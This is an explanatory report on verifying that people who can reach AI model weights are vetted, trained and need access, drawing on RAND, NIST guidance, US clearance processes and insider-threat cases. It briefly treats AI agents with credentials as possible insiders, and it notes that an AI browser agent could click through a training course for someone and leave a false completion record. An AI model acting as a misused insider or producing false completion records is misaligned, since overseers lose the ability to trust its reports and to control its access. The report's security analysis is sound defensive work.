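# Verifying who may reach sensitive AI model weights: vetting, security training and access checks

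## What must be true before someone may reach the weights

Model weights are the numbers in an AI model that its developer adjusts repeatedly during training, using very large amounts of data, until the outputs are good enough. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. Organisations that hold the weights of powerful models say that only vetted and trained people can reach them. Checking this claim means finding out who can in fact reach the weights and whether each of those people has been vetted and trained.

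### One copy is enough

The American research organisation RAND (2024) studied how and why thieves might steal model weights. The weights hold the result of all the expensive work of building a model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words) in 2024. He also needs the architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but this is a much smaller secret. Many engineers know it, and he might be able to work it out from the weights. Once he can run the model himself, he is free of the developer's restrictions and monitoring.

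A developer cannot take back a leaked copy of a model's weights. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Every copy therefore needs protection, because the weights are only as safe as the least secure server that holds them.

People can use a model without being able to reach its weights. A customer sends in text and gets text back. Many researchers can work in much the same way because, as RAND points out, most uses of the weights do not require free read access to the full set, and a developer can put a copy-resistant interface between the researcher and the weights. This section concerns people who could read or copy the weights, including an administrator who cannot currently open the files but can change the permissions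 to do so. Such an administrator has effective access, which covers everything an account can reach by any route, regardless of who is on the approved list.

### Who counts as an insider

An insider is anyone with authorised access, whether employee, contractor or vendor, who could do harm on purpose or by mistake. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on personnel security and AI, uses the word more narrowly, for a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. The US government's definition, quoted in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". Access rules need the wider definition because whoever grants access has to decide before any betrayal has happened, and because a careless engineer can compromise the weights as fully as a disloyal one.

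The people who can reach the weights can include people the developer doesn't employ. RAND's examples of vendors with access include specialists who help configure servers and outside security firms that handle a client's alerts. If a developer rents its computers, some of the cloud provider's staff may also be able to get at the machines or the encryption keys. Attackers breached the US Office of Personnel Management using a credential they had stolen from a subcontractor. The breach affected tens of millions of SF-86 records, the forms on which people seeking a security clearance give their histories.

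Software now holds credentials too. Pistillo and colleagues describe AI models that US agencies have deployed on classified networks with authorised access to files and systems. Most official definitions of an insider refer to a person, they note, so existing programmes may not cover these models. The nearest equivalents they propose to a criminal record check are adversarial testing and continuous monitoring. AI agents may also increase the number of people who can reach the weights, because anyone who can instruct an agent with access may have a route to them.

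### The claim as a relation between sets

Three conditions stand between a person and the weights, and each of them has its own vocabulary.

Vetting means checks on a person's identity, history and loyalties, which an organisation or a government makes before granting access. Eligibility is the resulting decision that the person may be trusted with a particular class of information. It does not by itself give access. Under continuous vetting, automated checks of criminal, financial and other records continue for as long as the person remains eligible. Training covers the security duties that go with access, and it usually has to be repeated. Need-to-know is a judgement that a person's present work requires a particular piece of information.

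Now let

- A be everyone with effective access to the weights,
- V everyone who has passed vetting, with a result that still stands,
- T everyone whose security training is current,
- N everyone with a present need.

The claim is then

A ⊆ V ∩ T ∩ N

The claim is that everyone who can reach the weights belongs to all three of the other groups. The reverse need not hold, since an organisation may vet and train hundreds of people who never get access. A single exception makes the claim false. Matching totals do not prove it, because a firm with forty people on its access list, forty completed vettings and forty training certificates can still have an untrained engineer with access if one of the certificates belongs to somebody in another department. The comparison has to be made person by person. It also needs a date, because all four groups change as people join, move and leave.

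Need (N) is the most subjective of the three conditions. Vetting and training each produce a dated result, whereas need is one person's opinion about another person's job. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of authorised people falls drastically, for example to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Two organisations could both meet all three conditions while authorising very different numbers of people.

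An assessor cannot inspect these sets directly. He has records: a list of people with access, which we can call A′, and files of who has passed vetting, finished training and shown a need, V′, T′ and N′. To get from the records to the claim he needs a chain with three links:

A ⊆ A′ ⊆ V′ ∩ T′ ∩ N′ ⊆ V ∩ T ∩ N

The left link holds if the list is complete, the middle link if everyone on the list has all three records, and the right link if the records are true today. The claim can fail in four ways, each of which breaks one link.

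- **A false record** breaks the right link. The training database contains a completed course that the person never took, or the personnel file contains a background check that nobody made.
- **A lapsed record** also breaks the right link. The person did take the course, three years ago, under a rule that requires it every year. Or she needed the weights for a project that has since ended.
- **A true record that does not govern access** breaks the middle link. The database correctly lists an engineer as untrained, and his account opens the weights anyway, because nobody consulted the database before switching the account on.
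- **A person missing from the list** breaks the left link. A contractor left in the spring and her account still works, or the staff who run the backups can restore a copy of the weights and nobody thought of them as having access.

The middle link can also hold by luck. If everyone on a small team happens to have taken the course, the records will match even if nothing would stop an untrained person from getting access, and they will keep matching until a new recruit puts off the course. Keeping the link intact requires an access gate, the step where a person or software grants or refuses access according to set conditions. An access review, a periodic check that each person with access still needs it and still meets the conditions, can catch lapsed records afterwards. It can also catch people missing from the approved list, but only if the reviewer starts from the accounts on the system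 rather than from that list.

### Paper controls and verified controls

A control is any rule or mechanism that is supposed to protect something. A paper control is one whose only evidence is a policy, a signature or a record that nobody has checked. A control is verified when someone has tested that the record is true and that access is refused without it. Because the difference lies in the evidence, the same sentence in two companies' policies can describe a paper control at one and a verified control at the other. A paper control may work well, but people outside the process, and often those inside it, have no grounds to believe that it does.

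The standard American guide to gathering such evidence is SP 800-53A, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government agency for measurement and technical standards. The assessor has to find out how far a control works as intended and produces the desired outcome. In *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), which announced the draft of the current edition, NIST warned that assessments are not about "generating paperwork to pass inspections or audits". NIST (2022) described the purpose in similar terms when it released the final text.

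A companion guide, *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), applies these methods to private organisations that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. RAND includes the underlying requirements among the measures it recommends for weights once insiders are part of the threat. The guide allows two findings, "satisfied" and "other than satisfied", and the second may also mean that the assessor could not get enough information to decide. An organisation that cannot produce the evidence therefore does not pass, and it is right that the burden falls on the organisation. The three links above form the outline of what the guide calls an assurance case, a body of evidence arranged as an argument that some claim about a system is true.

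### Three ways to check "no training, no access"

NIST's glossary entry for *assessment method* lists three ways an assessor can obtain evidence: examine, interview and test. Applying them to a simple rule, that nobody gets access to the weights without current security training, shows how much they differ.

NIST's definition of *examine* covers checking, inspecting, reviewing, observing, studying or analysing. An assessor who only reads the policy, the course material and the training records learns that the rule exists and that somebody keeps records. He learns much more by comparing the date each account first got access with the date its owner finished the course. Every account that got access before its owner finished the course is a past breach of the rule. Finding no breaches is weaker evidence, because a small team may have followed the rule by luck and the recorded dates could be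 false.

NIST defines an interview as a discussion that helps the assessor understand something or leads him to evidence. The administrator who creates the accounts may explain something no document would contain, such as that new staff get access on their first day "so that they can start" and take the course within the month. If an engineer cannot recall anything from a course he supposedly finished last week, the assessor has reason to doubt the record. But people describe the process as they believe it is, or as they would like it to be, so an interview alone cannot show what the system does.

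NIST defines a test, in its *Test* entry, as exercising something under specified conditions and comparing actual with expected behaviour. Here the expected behaviour is a refusal, so the assessor sets up a test account that meets every condition except training and requests access by the normal route. If the request fails, he adds the training record and asks again, because the first request might have failed for an unrelated reason, such as a mistyped group name. Then he lets the training expire and checks whether access stops, and how soon. NIST cautions in the earlier edition of SP 800-53A that some assessment procedures can disrupt a working system, so an organisation may prefer to run the test on a dummy file under the same access rules as the weights.

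Of the three methods, only the test directly shows whether the record controls access. It can't detect false records, because a gate that opens for a forged certificate is working as designed. It also can't detect people who reach the weights by another route. Finding those failures takes extensive examination and interviews. In the earlier edition, NIST grades every method by depth, meaning rigour and detail, and by coverage, meaning how many things and people the assessor looks at. Testing one account on one route provides little coverage for a claim that a single exception would disprove.

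An assessor could mark the official procedures for training and access enforcement as satisfied without ever testing whether an untrained person can get in. For role-based training, Ross and Pillitteri have the assessor determine whether staff receive training before the organisation authorises their access. They suggest testing the mechanisms that manage training. In a separate procedure on access enforcement, the assessor determines whether the system enforces approved authorisations. A third procedure, on account management, can link the two because it requires the organisation to create accounts in accordance with its own policy, prerequisites and criteria. If the organisation lists training as a prerequisite, the assessor has a reason to test whether access depends on it.

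The meaning of "current" can also vary, because the guide lets each organisation set the interval between training courses. The organisation also sets how soon account managers must be told that someone's need-to-know has changed. Longer periods make the requirement easier to meet but less useful.

### What the claim leaves out

Even if every check works, a vetted and trained person with a real need for access can still steal the weights. Pistillo and colleagues list Robert Hanssen of the FBI, Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the contractor Edward Snowden and the army analyst Chelsea Manning among insiders whose jobs gave them authorised access to classified material. Better proof that these people had passed their checks would probably not have stopped them.

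Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders turn after joining, rather than arriving with hostile intentions. The figures include only insiders who were caught, and careful infiltrators may be harder to catch, so the true balance is uncertain. Even so, a check made only at hiring comes too early for many of the people it is meant to stop. Martin and Mercer also note that insiders typically acquire access beyond what their role gives them, so A tends to grow after the list is approved. They concede that many personnel security practices are supported by only limited evidence. Membership of V shows that a person passed a process, but the relation assumes, without testing it, that the process is good at picking out trustworthy people.

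An outsider can also get in through an insider's account. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, for which a fix had been available for more than two years. Checks on vetting, training and need do not stop a thief who uses a trusted employee's account, because the employee has already met them.

RAND therefore mostly recommends other measures against insiders: fewer people with access, interfaces that make copying hard, monitoring, and approval by more than one person. The last of these, two-person control, requires a second authorised person to approve a sensitive action or be present for it. All these measures depend on knowing who is in A. A two-person rule on the main storage system does little if an unlisted backup administrator can restore the weights alone.

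## Vetting the person and confirming that the vetting took place

Vetting can support a claim about access only if someone other than the applicant can confirm that it took place. The US government vets people for classified work through a government-wide process and records the decisions in central databases, where a security officer at another agency or company can look them up. A private company typically buys a background check from a vendor and keeps the report on file.

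### From sponsorship to a decision

People can apply for a US security clearance only if a federal agency, or a company doing classified work for one, sponsors them because their job requires access. The company must first have its own clearance. According to the National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101*, a government customer or an already cleared contractor must request that clearance and show that a specific contract calls for classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the Pentagon agency that does most federal vetting, then examines the company's owners, foreign ties and senior managers. Federal regulations in the eCFR also require the company's security officials to pass an investigation. An AI developer without classified contracts therefore has no ordinary way to get clearances for the engineers who handle its weights.

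The applicant then fills in the SF-86, which covers homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use and arrests, often going back seven or ten years. A deliberately false answer is a crime. Investigators use the answers as their list of things to check, so mistakes cause delay. In the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June), investigators sent back 2.9% of cases, which took an average of 12.5 days each to correct, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council oversees Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of federal vetting that began in 2018. It plans to replace the SF-86 with a simpler questionnaire for all vetting by September 2027, but DCSA collected only a few hundred of the new forms in the April to June quarter of 2026.

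How thoroughly investigators check a person depends on the tier of investigation the job requires. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the government's move from five tiers to three. The low tier covers low-risk jobs and passes to buildings or computer systems. A Secret clearance requires the moderate tier. The high tier is for Top Secret clearances, sensitive compartmented information (intelligence restricted to specially approved people) and Q access, the Energy Department's highest level. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95% of federal investigations, and about two dozen other agencies do the rest. Investigators search police, court and credit records. For Top Secret, they also interview the applicant in person and talk to people who know the applicant,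 such as colleagues and neighbours.

An adjudicator then weighs the findings against published guidelines. The version in the eCFR (1998) calls for examining "a sufficient period of a person's life". The guidelines now in force, Security Executive Agent Directive 4 of 2017, list thirteen areas of concern, including foreign influence, finances, drug use, personal conduct and the handling of protected information. For each area, they list facts that count for and against the applicant. For example, a large medical debt that the applicant disclosed and is paying off matters less than a smaller debt that he hid. If doubt remains, the adjudicator must refuse. Software can decide the simplest cases, and the Performance Accountability Council counts 39 agencies using it, against a target of 68. Because the guidelines are published, an agency relying on a decision knows what standard the adjudicator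 was supposed to apply, although adjudicators may still reach different answers.

A favourable decision makes the person eligible. Before his employer can give him access, he must also have a need-to-know and sign a nondisclosure agreement.

All this takes months. According to figures that DCSA gave to contractors in 2026, published by the recruitment site ClearanceJobs, an initial Top Secret case for a contractor's employee took 243 days on average: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate. A Secret case took 197 days, including 117 for adjudication. Adjudication was the longest stage in both, so hiring more investigators would not shorten it.

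The Performance Accountability Council reports that investigations alone, across all types of applicant, took an average of 82 days for high-risk cases and 57 for moderate-risk ones, against targets of 45 and 15. Until that quarter, it had counted only the fastest 90% of cases, a method that gives averages of 67 and 49 days. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives 60 and 40 days for the same quarter, apparently using the same older method, and the council does not explain the difference.

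Because the process is slow, agencies let most people start work before it ends. They make a preliminary decision from the form, the fingerprints and a few especially informative record checks while the full investigation continues. The council estimates that about 80% of people undergoing vetting don't have to wait for the final decision, though only about half of agencies supplied data and it has limited means of auditing them. A preliminary decision is not a clearance. Because people can start work on the basis of one, a security officer can't tell from a staff badge, or a start date two years ago, whether the vetting ever finished.

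### Looking up someone else's decision

Suppose an engineer joins a defence contractor and says she already holds a Top Secret clearance from her last job. Her new security officer looks her up in the Defense Information System for Security (DISS), the Pentagon's database of clearance decisions, so he doesn't have to rely on her word or ring her old manager.

The officer searches by Social Security number and checks the name and date of birth on the record against her identity documents. The record shows her level of eligibility, the date of the decision, the agency that made it and the investigation the decision was based on. It also shows any open security incident and her status in continuous vetting. If the record supports her claim and her new job requires access, the officer links her record to his own office and enters the access he is giving her. The link makes his office responsible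 for her, and DISS sends notices about her there. If no office is responsible for a person, notice of a suspension may not reach anyone who can act on it.

With this procedure the officer relies on the database instead of the engineer, which is a great improvement because she can't edit it. But the people and software that can edit it may still make errors. DCSA has had to correct DISS records that wrongly showed people as no longer enrolled in continuous vetting. A later release of the software, in April 2026, added a 45-day grace period for people who drop out of enrolment, according to *DCSA Enhances Continuous Vetting Process with New DISS Update*, a summary on the procurement site SamSearch. An officer who checked only the level of eligibility would miss that status. The Performance Accountability Council also notes that its count of eligible Pentagon personnel includes people who have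 left but whose eligibility has not yet run out. Eligibility is therefore poor evidence that someone still works in a cleared job.

The accuracy of the underlying files is largely unknown. GAO compared 305 statistics that seven agencies had reported to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees clearances, with statistics it calculated from the agencies' own case data. It found 39% inaccurate and another 24% incomplete. Among the figures on how long cases took, 86% were inaccurate, mostly because of a calculation method that did not follow the office's guidance. These errors are in totals and do not show that DISS lists people without clearances as cleared. But GAO could not test whether the case data matched what had happened, so it would not have detected a file that recorded an investigation nobody had done. By July 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence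 had implemented one of the 14 recommendations that GAO had marked as priorities the year before, and GAO (2026) still listed personnel vetting among the areas needing prompt attention.

Agencies are supposed to accept each other's decisions without repeating the investigation, which is called reciprocity. GAO found no reliable data on how often they do. Part of the problem is technical, because the decisions are stored in several systems, one of them classified, and some agencies have had difficulty accessing the classified one. The Performance Accountability Council's 2026 figures show that the Pentagon takes up to two days to accept a transfer between its own organisations. The council can't yet give a figure for the government as a whole.

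The planned successor, the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), is meant to support the whole vetting process, from form to monitoring. The Pentagon began building it in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, puts spending on NBIS and the older systems at $2.4 billion through fiscal 2024, with another $2.2 billion to come by 2031. After a pause in 2024, the Pentagon switched to mostly modernising the old systems instead of building an entirely new one. It aims to finish development by the end of fiscal 2027. GAO considers the cost estimate reliable but not the schedule, so security officers may depend on DISS for some time.

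### Watching for what changes afterwards

Until recently, the government reinvestigated cleared people every few years. A debt or arrest just after a reinvestigation might go unnoticed for years unless the person or someone else reported it. Continuous vetting fills these gaps with automated record searches. When a search finds something, staff review the alert and decide whether it needs an investigation.

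Continuous vetting has now nearly replaced periodic reinvestigation for national security jobs. The Performance Accountability Council reports that agencies scheduled 7,716 periodic reinvestigations in the second quarter of fiscal 2025 and 73 in the third quarter of fiscal 2026. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) stopped offering them at the end of June. Defence contractors now update a questionnaire every five years instead of being reinvestigated, Smith (2026) reports in *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors*. In February 2026, DCSA also began extending Rap Back to more contractors (DCSA, 2026). This FBI service keeps a person's fingerprints and notifies the employer's vetting agency if police later arrest someone with matching prints.

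Enrolment varies widely by group. The council says that all national security personnel are enrolled, and GAO repeats this claim without having checked it. Enrolment is 78% for the federal workforce overall and 54% for "nonsensitive public trust" jobs, in which abuse could damage the public's trust in the government but not national security. Contractors account for roughly 984,000 enrolments with DCSA, about a quarter of its total, according to ClearanceJobs.

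Enrolment figures are hard to interpret, partly because the national security population is on an intermediate version of the service. The council doesn't expect to move it to the full version until fiscal 2028. Czyz told Congress that alerts rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to over 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2025. According to the council's supplementary figures, the number of alerts awaiting investigation grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single quarter of 2026. The council rates the government's overall progress on managing personnel risk as "poor".

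Contractors have complained that nobody tells them how long an alert takes to resolve. At a meeting reported by ClearanceJobs, they told DCSA that many of the people flagged are still working in trusted positions, and that an open case can stop someone moving to a new contract or programme. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that DCSA is now collecting more information on how it handles alerts. An assessor would most want to know the resolution time, because a system that finds an arrest overnight but takes eight months to act on it gives much less protection than the enrolment rate suggests. An officer reading DISS sees the same "enrolled" status whether alerts are resolved quickly or slowly.

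Even prompt handling would not reveal everything, because continuous vetting finds only events that leave a record in a database connected to it. It can find a bankruptcy, but not a private conversation with a foreign intelligence officer or a growing sympathy for the officer's cause.

### What a commercial check covers

A commercial check is much less extensive. The employer gets the candidate's consent and sends a name, date of birth and government ID number to a vendor. The vendor confirms that these details belong to the same person, searches court records and criminal databases, and contacts former employers and universities or queries services that hold their records. The report usually arrives within days or weeks. The employer files it, and most companies don't repeat the check, although some vendors now sell continuing searches for new criminal records.

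The employer also has fewer investigative powers than a government. It can't compel foreign banks or landlords to answer questions, and the law limits what it may ask and what information it may use. The two processes compare roughly as follows.

| What there is to find | US clearance at the high tier | Typical commercial check |
|---|---|---|
| An invented degree or job | Likely to find it, through records and interviews | Likely to find it, if the vendor contacts the source directly |
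| A criminal conviction | Likely to find it, through fingerprints | Likely to find it if the vendor searches the right courts under the right name |
| Serious debt | Likely to find it, at the start and later | Finds it only if the employer orders a credit report |
| Undisclosed foreign contacts | May find them, through interviews and travel records | Does not normally look |
| A borrowed identity | Fingerprints and interviews in person make it difficult | May approve it, because the borrowed record is genuine |
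| A change after hiring | Finds some changes, through continuous vetting | Finds nothing unless the employer buys monitoring |

Martin and Mercer set out four components of trustworthiness: good intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. Degrees and past jobs are mainly evidence of competence, and a clean criminal record is weak evidence of integrity. A commercial background check provides almost no evidence of intentions, which matter most where the danger is deliberate theft.

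The hardest case for both commercial checks and clearance investigations is a recruit placed by a foreign intelligence service. A competent service would choose someone with a real name, a real degree, no arrests and no debts. A commercial check would confirm all of these, with the same result as for an honest candidate. A clearance investigation has some chance of detecting the recruit, because investigators ask about foreign ties and might find that the applicant's account differs from what acquaintances remember. But it cannot reliably find a relationship that both sides have carefully hidden. Ana Montes had already agreed to work for Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, and she stayed there until her arrest in 2001.

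In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) ask AI developers to describe background checks for high-risk roles. They count thorough vetting as evidence of safety, but they too accept that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk from foreign agents.

Instead of placing a recruit, foreign services can also approach someone the organisation has already vetted. Mondaq's *Defense Counterintelligence And Security Agency Report Reveals Threats To U.S. Cleared Industry* summarises DCSA's latest threat report, which covers about 2,900 incidents in fiscal 2025 in which foreign entities sought sensitive information from cleared companies. Cleared experts were the main target, in 28% of incidents. Sending in résumés had been the main tactic the year before. The report covers only incidents that companies noticed and reported,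 and an obviously suspicious email is easier to notice than a well-prepared applicant. If the shift towards approaching vetted staff is real, it strengthens the case for checks that continue after hiring, where commercial vetting is weakest.

A private developer could ask for something between the two. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks work that would make AI more secure, drawing on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. Its priority areas include vetting adapted to people with access to sensitive AI capabilities, but participants did not rank this among the ten most important.

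### When the confirmation is wrong

The largest known failure in American vetting involved the paperwork behind the central record. US Investigations Services (USIS), a private company, did much of the government's investigative work under a contract that required it to review the quality of each case before handing it over. In a complaint of January 2014, the Justice Department alleged that USIS had skipped this step to increase its revenue, a practice staff called "flushing". The department said that between March 2008 and September 2012 the company passed on at least 665,000 investigations as complete, about 40% of the cases it delivered, when some of the reports in them had not had the required review.

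USIS said the allegations concerned a small group over a limited period and the conduct was contrary to its values. It also said it had since changed its leadership and strengthened its controls. In August 2015, USIS and its parent company settled by giving up their claim to at least $30 million in government payments. The settlement did not establish liability, so the number remains an allegation.

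A missing review does not mean that the fieldwork was bad or that any particular person should have failed. The case matters for verification because an officer looking someone up afterwards would have found a completed investigation and a valid decision, even if the company had flushed the case without review. Somebody had to go back to the case files or talk to employees to discover the difference, and an employee was the first to sue. Anyone who relies on a vendor has the same problem, and can reduce the risk by having someone else, preferably someone the vendor does not pay, repeat a sample of finished checks.

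A more recent and different kind of failure occurred at airports. Newhouse (2026), in *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds*, describes an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which found that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had failed to enforce its own screening rules at about 20 airports. Workers received badges before their checks were complete. Some kept active badges for months after the agency had issued notices disqualifying them, so the vetting had reached the right result but had not ended their access. Biometric Update's *TSA moves toward FBI national security checks as audit exposes identity failures* reports that the auditors also found some workers missing from the FBI's fingerprint monitoring, and that some checks had used inaccurate identity information, which can produce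 a clean result even when nobody has lied.

North Korean IT workers have exploited this weakness. A worker abroad applies for a remote job using the stolen or rented identity of a real American. The vendor checks the American and accurately reports finding nothing wrong. An accomplice in the United States receives the company laptop and connects it, so the new employee appears to be working from an American address.

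In July 2024 KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, announced that it had hired one of these workers as a software engineer for its AI team. It had interviewed him four times by video, checked his references and run a background check, which came back clean because the identity was genuine. His photograph was a stock picture altered with AI. His company computer began loading malicious software soon after it arrived, and KnowBe4's security staff isolated it the same day. The company said that he had not gained access to any of its data. His access as a new employee was limited, and the outcome might have been worse if he had waited a few months before doing anything suspicious.

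KnowBe4 was unusual mainly in disclosing what happened. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced that workers in schemes of this type had got jobs at more than 100 American companies. In November 2025 it announced guilty pleas in further cases affecting more than 136 companies. These figures include only what prosecutors can prove, so the real number is probably higher. Most of these workers seem to have wanted the salary, which goes to the North Korean government. But the job also gives them an employee's access, and some have stolen data and demanded money for it.

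The vendor could not have solved this alone, because the employer had asked it only to check a name. Nobody established that the name belonged to the man on the screen. Someone has to meet the new employee, compare his face with an original identity document and confirm that the document carries the same details the vendor checked. This meeting takes little effort for a person who will have access to model weights, and it should happen before the employer creates his account. An impostor would find it much harder to pass the high tier of a clearance, since he would have to give fingerprints, sit through an interview and produce neighbours who remember him.

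### Whether passing predicts anything

Even if every record is true and every identity is genuine, the organisation has shown only that its people passed vetting, not that they are less likely to betray it. Spies who passed vetting are the obvious evidence against the second claim.

In a study for the Defense Department's personnel security research centre, Katherine Herbig examined Americans who had spied between 1947 and 2007. She found that 37% of those who began after 1990 had no clearance giving them access to classified information, so about six in ten held one. Some passed more than one check while spying. Aldrich Ames of the CIA, for example, passed polygraph examinations in 1986 and 1991 while selling secrets to Moscow.

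If only cleared people can reach the secrets, nearly everyone who steals them directly will have a clearance, however good the vetting is. The figure therefore can't show that vetting doesn't work. Suppose 100,000 people apply and ten of them work for a foreign service. Vetting catches eight of the ten and wrongly rejects 2% of the honest applicants.

- Before vetting, 10 in 100,000 applicants are hostile, or 1 in 10,000.
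- The process rejects about 2,008 people, of whom 8 are hostile.
- It passes about 97,992 people, of whom 2 are hostile, or about 1 in 49,000.

In this example, vetting cuts the risk to about a fifth of what it was. Yet the two spies who get in both hold valid clearances, and only about one in 250 of the people rejected is a spy. A critic who studies those two spies will think the process useless, as will an honest applicant who is among the 2,000 rejected.

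Defenders of vetting also argue that it discourages some people from applying. Someone with a secret to hide may not want to give an investigator a list of his friends, and a foreign service may decide that an attempt isn't worth the effort. This is a fair point, but these people don't appear in any statistics, so we don't know how many there are. The 80% in the example is also invented, and nobody knows the real figure. To measure it properly, an agency would have to give secrets to a random selection of the people it had rejected and see what they did.

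Vetting at hiring can miss people who turn later. Ames joined the CIA long before he began to spy, and Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders also turned after joining. Continuous vetting is a sensible response, and its alerts include information nobody had reported before, according to the Performance Accountability Council. But an alert about an unreported arrest or debt doesn't show that continuous vetting catches spies who would otherwise have gone undetected.

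Companies could collect slightly better evidence about their own vetting. Delaney and colleagues ask AI developers to report the number of people flagged as possible insider risks and any security violations by employees and contractors, whether or not anyone meant harm. If a developer found that staff who had undergone deeper checks broke fewer rules than others in similar jobs, that would be some evidence that the checks select for careful people. It would be weaker evidence that they screen out the rare employee who follows every other rule but eventually copies the weights.

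## Security training and what a completion record proves

Besides passing vetting, people with access need security training, which teaches them how to store and share protected material, whom to tell when something goes wrong, and how a foreign intelligence service might approach them. The usual evidence of training is a completion record, a line in a database that gives a name, a course and a date. The employer typically runs the course and keeps the record, so an assessor can't check it with an outside investigator or against a central register, as is possible with a clearance.

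### What the rules require, and when

Under the regulations in the eCFR, a company that does classified work for the US government must give employees an initial briefing before they get access to classified information. The briefing covers threats from spies and insiders, the classification system, cybersecurity, the employee's duties and what she must report. It also covers the penalties for disclosing classified information, even if she has not yet signed a nondisclosure agreement.

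Employees must also complete insider-threat training before they get access, and every year after that. The training must cover how adversaries recruit trusted insiders, how to recognise a colleague who may be a threat, and how to report one. The company must also give a general refresher every 12 months, which can be a group briefing, an interactive video or just reading material, and keep records of what it offered and who took part. For the insider-threat training, the company also needs a procedure to "validate" which employees have completed it, but the regulation does not say what validation involves, and none of these provisions requires a test.

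The eCFR similarly requires government agencies to give yearly refresher training to employees who create, process or handle classified information. Employees whose duties call for specialised training must get it within six months of starting those duties, so some may lawfully do the work for up to six months before being trained.

The clearest penalty for a lapse in training is losing the authority to classify information. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, requires officials who make the initial decision to classify information to take training every calendar year. People who carry existing markings over into new documents must take it every two years. Anyone who misses the deadline loses the authority to classify until they complete the training, although an agency can grant a waiver if the cause was unavoidable. The eCFR applies the two-year rule to contractors.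 The rule stops an analyst whose training has lapsed from marking a new report Secret, but it does not stop her from opening Secret reports she could already open.

People who use Pentagon networks take a separate online course, the Cyber Awareness Challenge. The department required it annually for years, but in September 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to require it less often. A law Congress passed in December 2025 gives the department a year to add material on AI to its mandatory cybersecurity training, but does not set how often people must take that training (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515*, 2025).

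Civilian systems follow SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of controls. Control AT-2 requires general security training for everyone who uses a system, when they start and then at an interval the organisation chooses. AT-3 requires training for particular roles, before the organisation authorises access or the person begins the duties. AT-4 requires the organisation to document and monitor training and to keep each person's records for a period it chooses. Practical exercises are optional. An AI developer that follows the catalogue would have to define "people who can read or copy the weights" as a role with its own course, or those people might get only the general training.

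In the Pentagon's own checklist for reviewers, STIG Viewer's *Security Training* (2025) cites these controls and rates a failure to train all employees as a finding of medium severity. Another item, STIG Viewer's *Position of Trust* (2025), explains the requirement by saying that the better people understand their security duties, the better they carry them out. Reviewers then check that the training covers the right topics. But reading the syllabus doesn't test whether the course improves understanding or whether better understanding improves conduct.

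### Four things a record might mean

A completion record could be evidence of any of the following, which become harder to establish further down the table.

| What happened | Evidence that would show it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody opened the course | A log entry in the training system | Nobody read it |
| The right person finished it | A login with that person's ID card or hardware key, or attendance in a room, and times that fit the length of the course | The person paid no attention |
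| The person learned the content | A supervised test with unfamiliar questions, and another some months later | The person knows the rule but ignores it under pressure |
| The person's behaviour changed | Conduct at work, compared with that of similar people who have not taken the course | The change fades, or does not extend to other situations |

Most organisations track security training by counting completions. The 2026 review *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* points out that this measures compliance with a training policy, not awareness.

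Many people who open a training course may not finish it. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues measured how long staff at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system, spent on training pages about phishing. Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to make people open a harmful link or give away a password. Between 37% and 51% of sessions lasted zero seconds, depending on the version of the page, though browser software that blocks the timer may account for some of these. People clicked the button to mark the training complete in only 24% of sessions.

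The person named in a completion record may not have taken the course. An assistant can take it for a manager, and an AI agent that controls a web browser can click through the slides for either of them.

Tests have the same weakness. In 2019 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that auditors at the accounting firm KPMG had shared answers to internal training exams. Some had also changed a setting to lower the pass mark, and at times passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers right. The results alone would not have revealed either practice.

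People who do learn from a course also forget what they learned. Ho and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people's scores on security quizzes rose after a course but had returned to their original level four or five months later. In another study, the gain disappeared after one month. A certificate valid for a year may therefore outlast the knowledge it certifies by many months.

### What field experiments found

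Researchers know more about phishing training than about most other kinds of security training, because an employer can send its staff fake phishing emails and count how many click.

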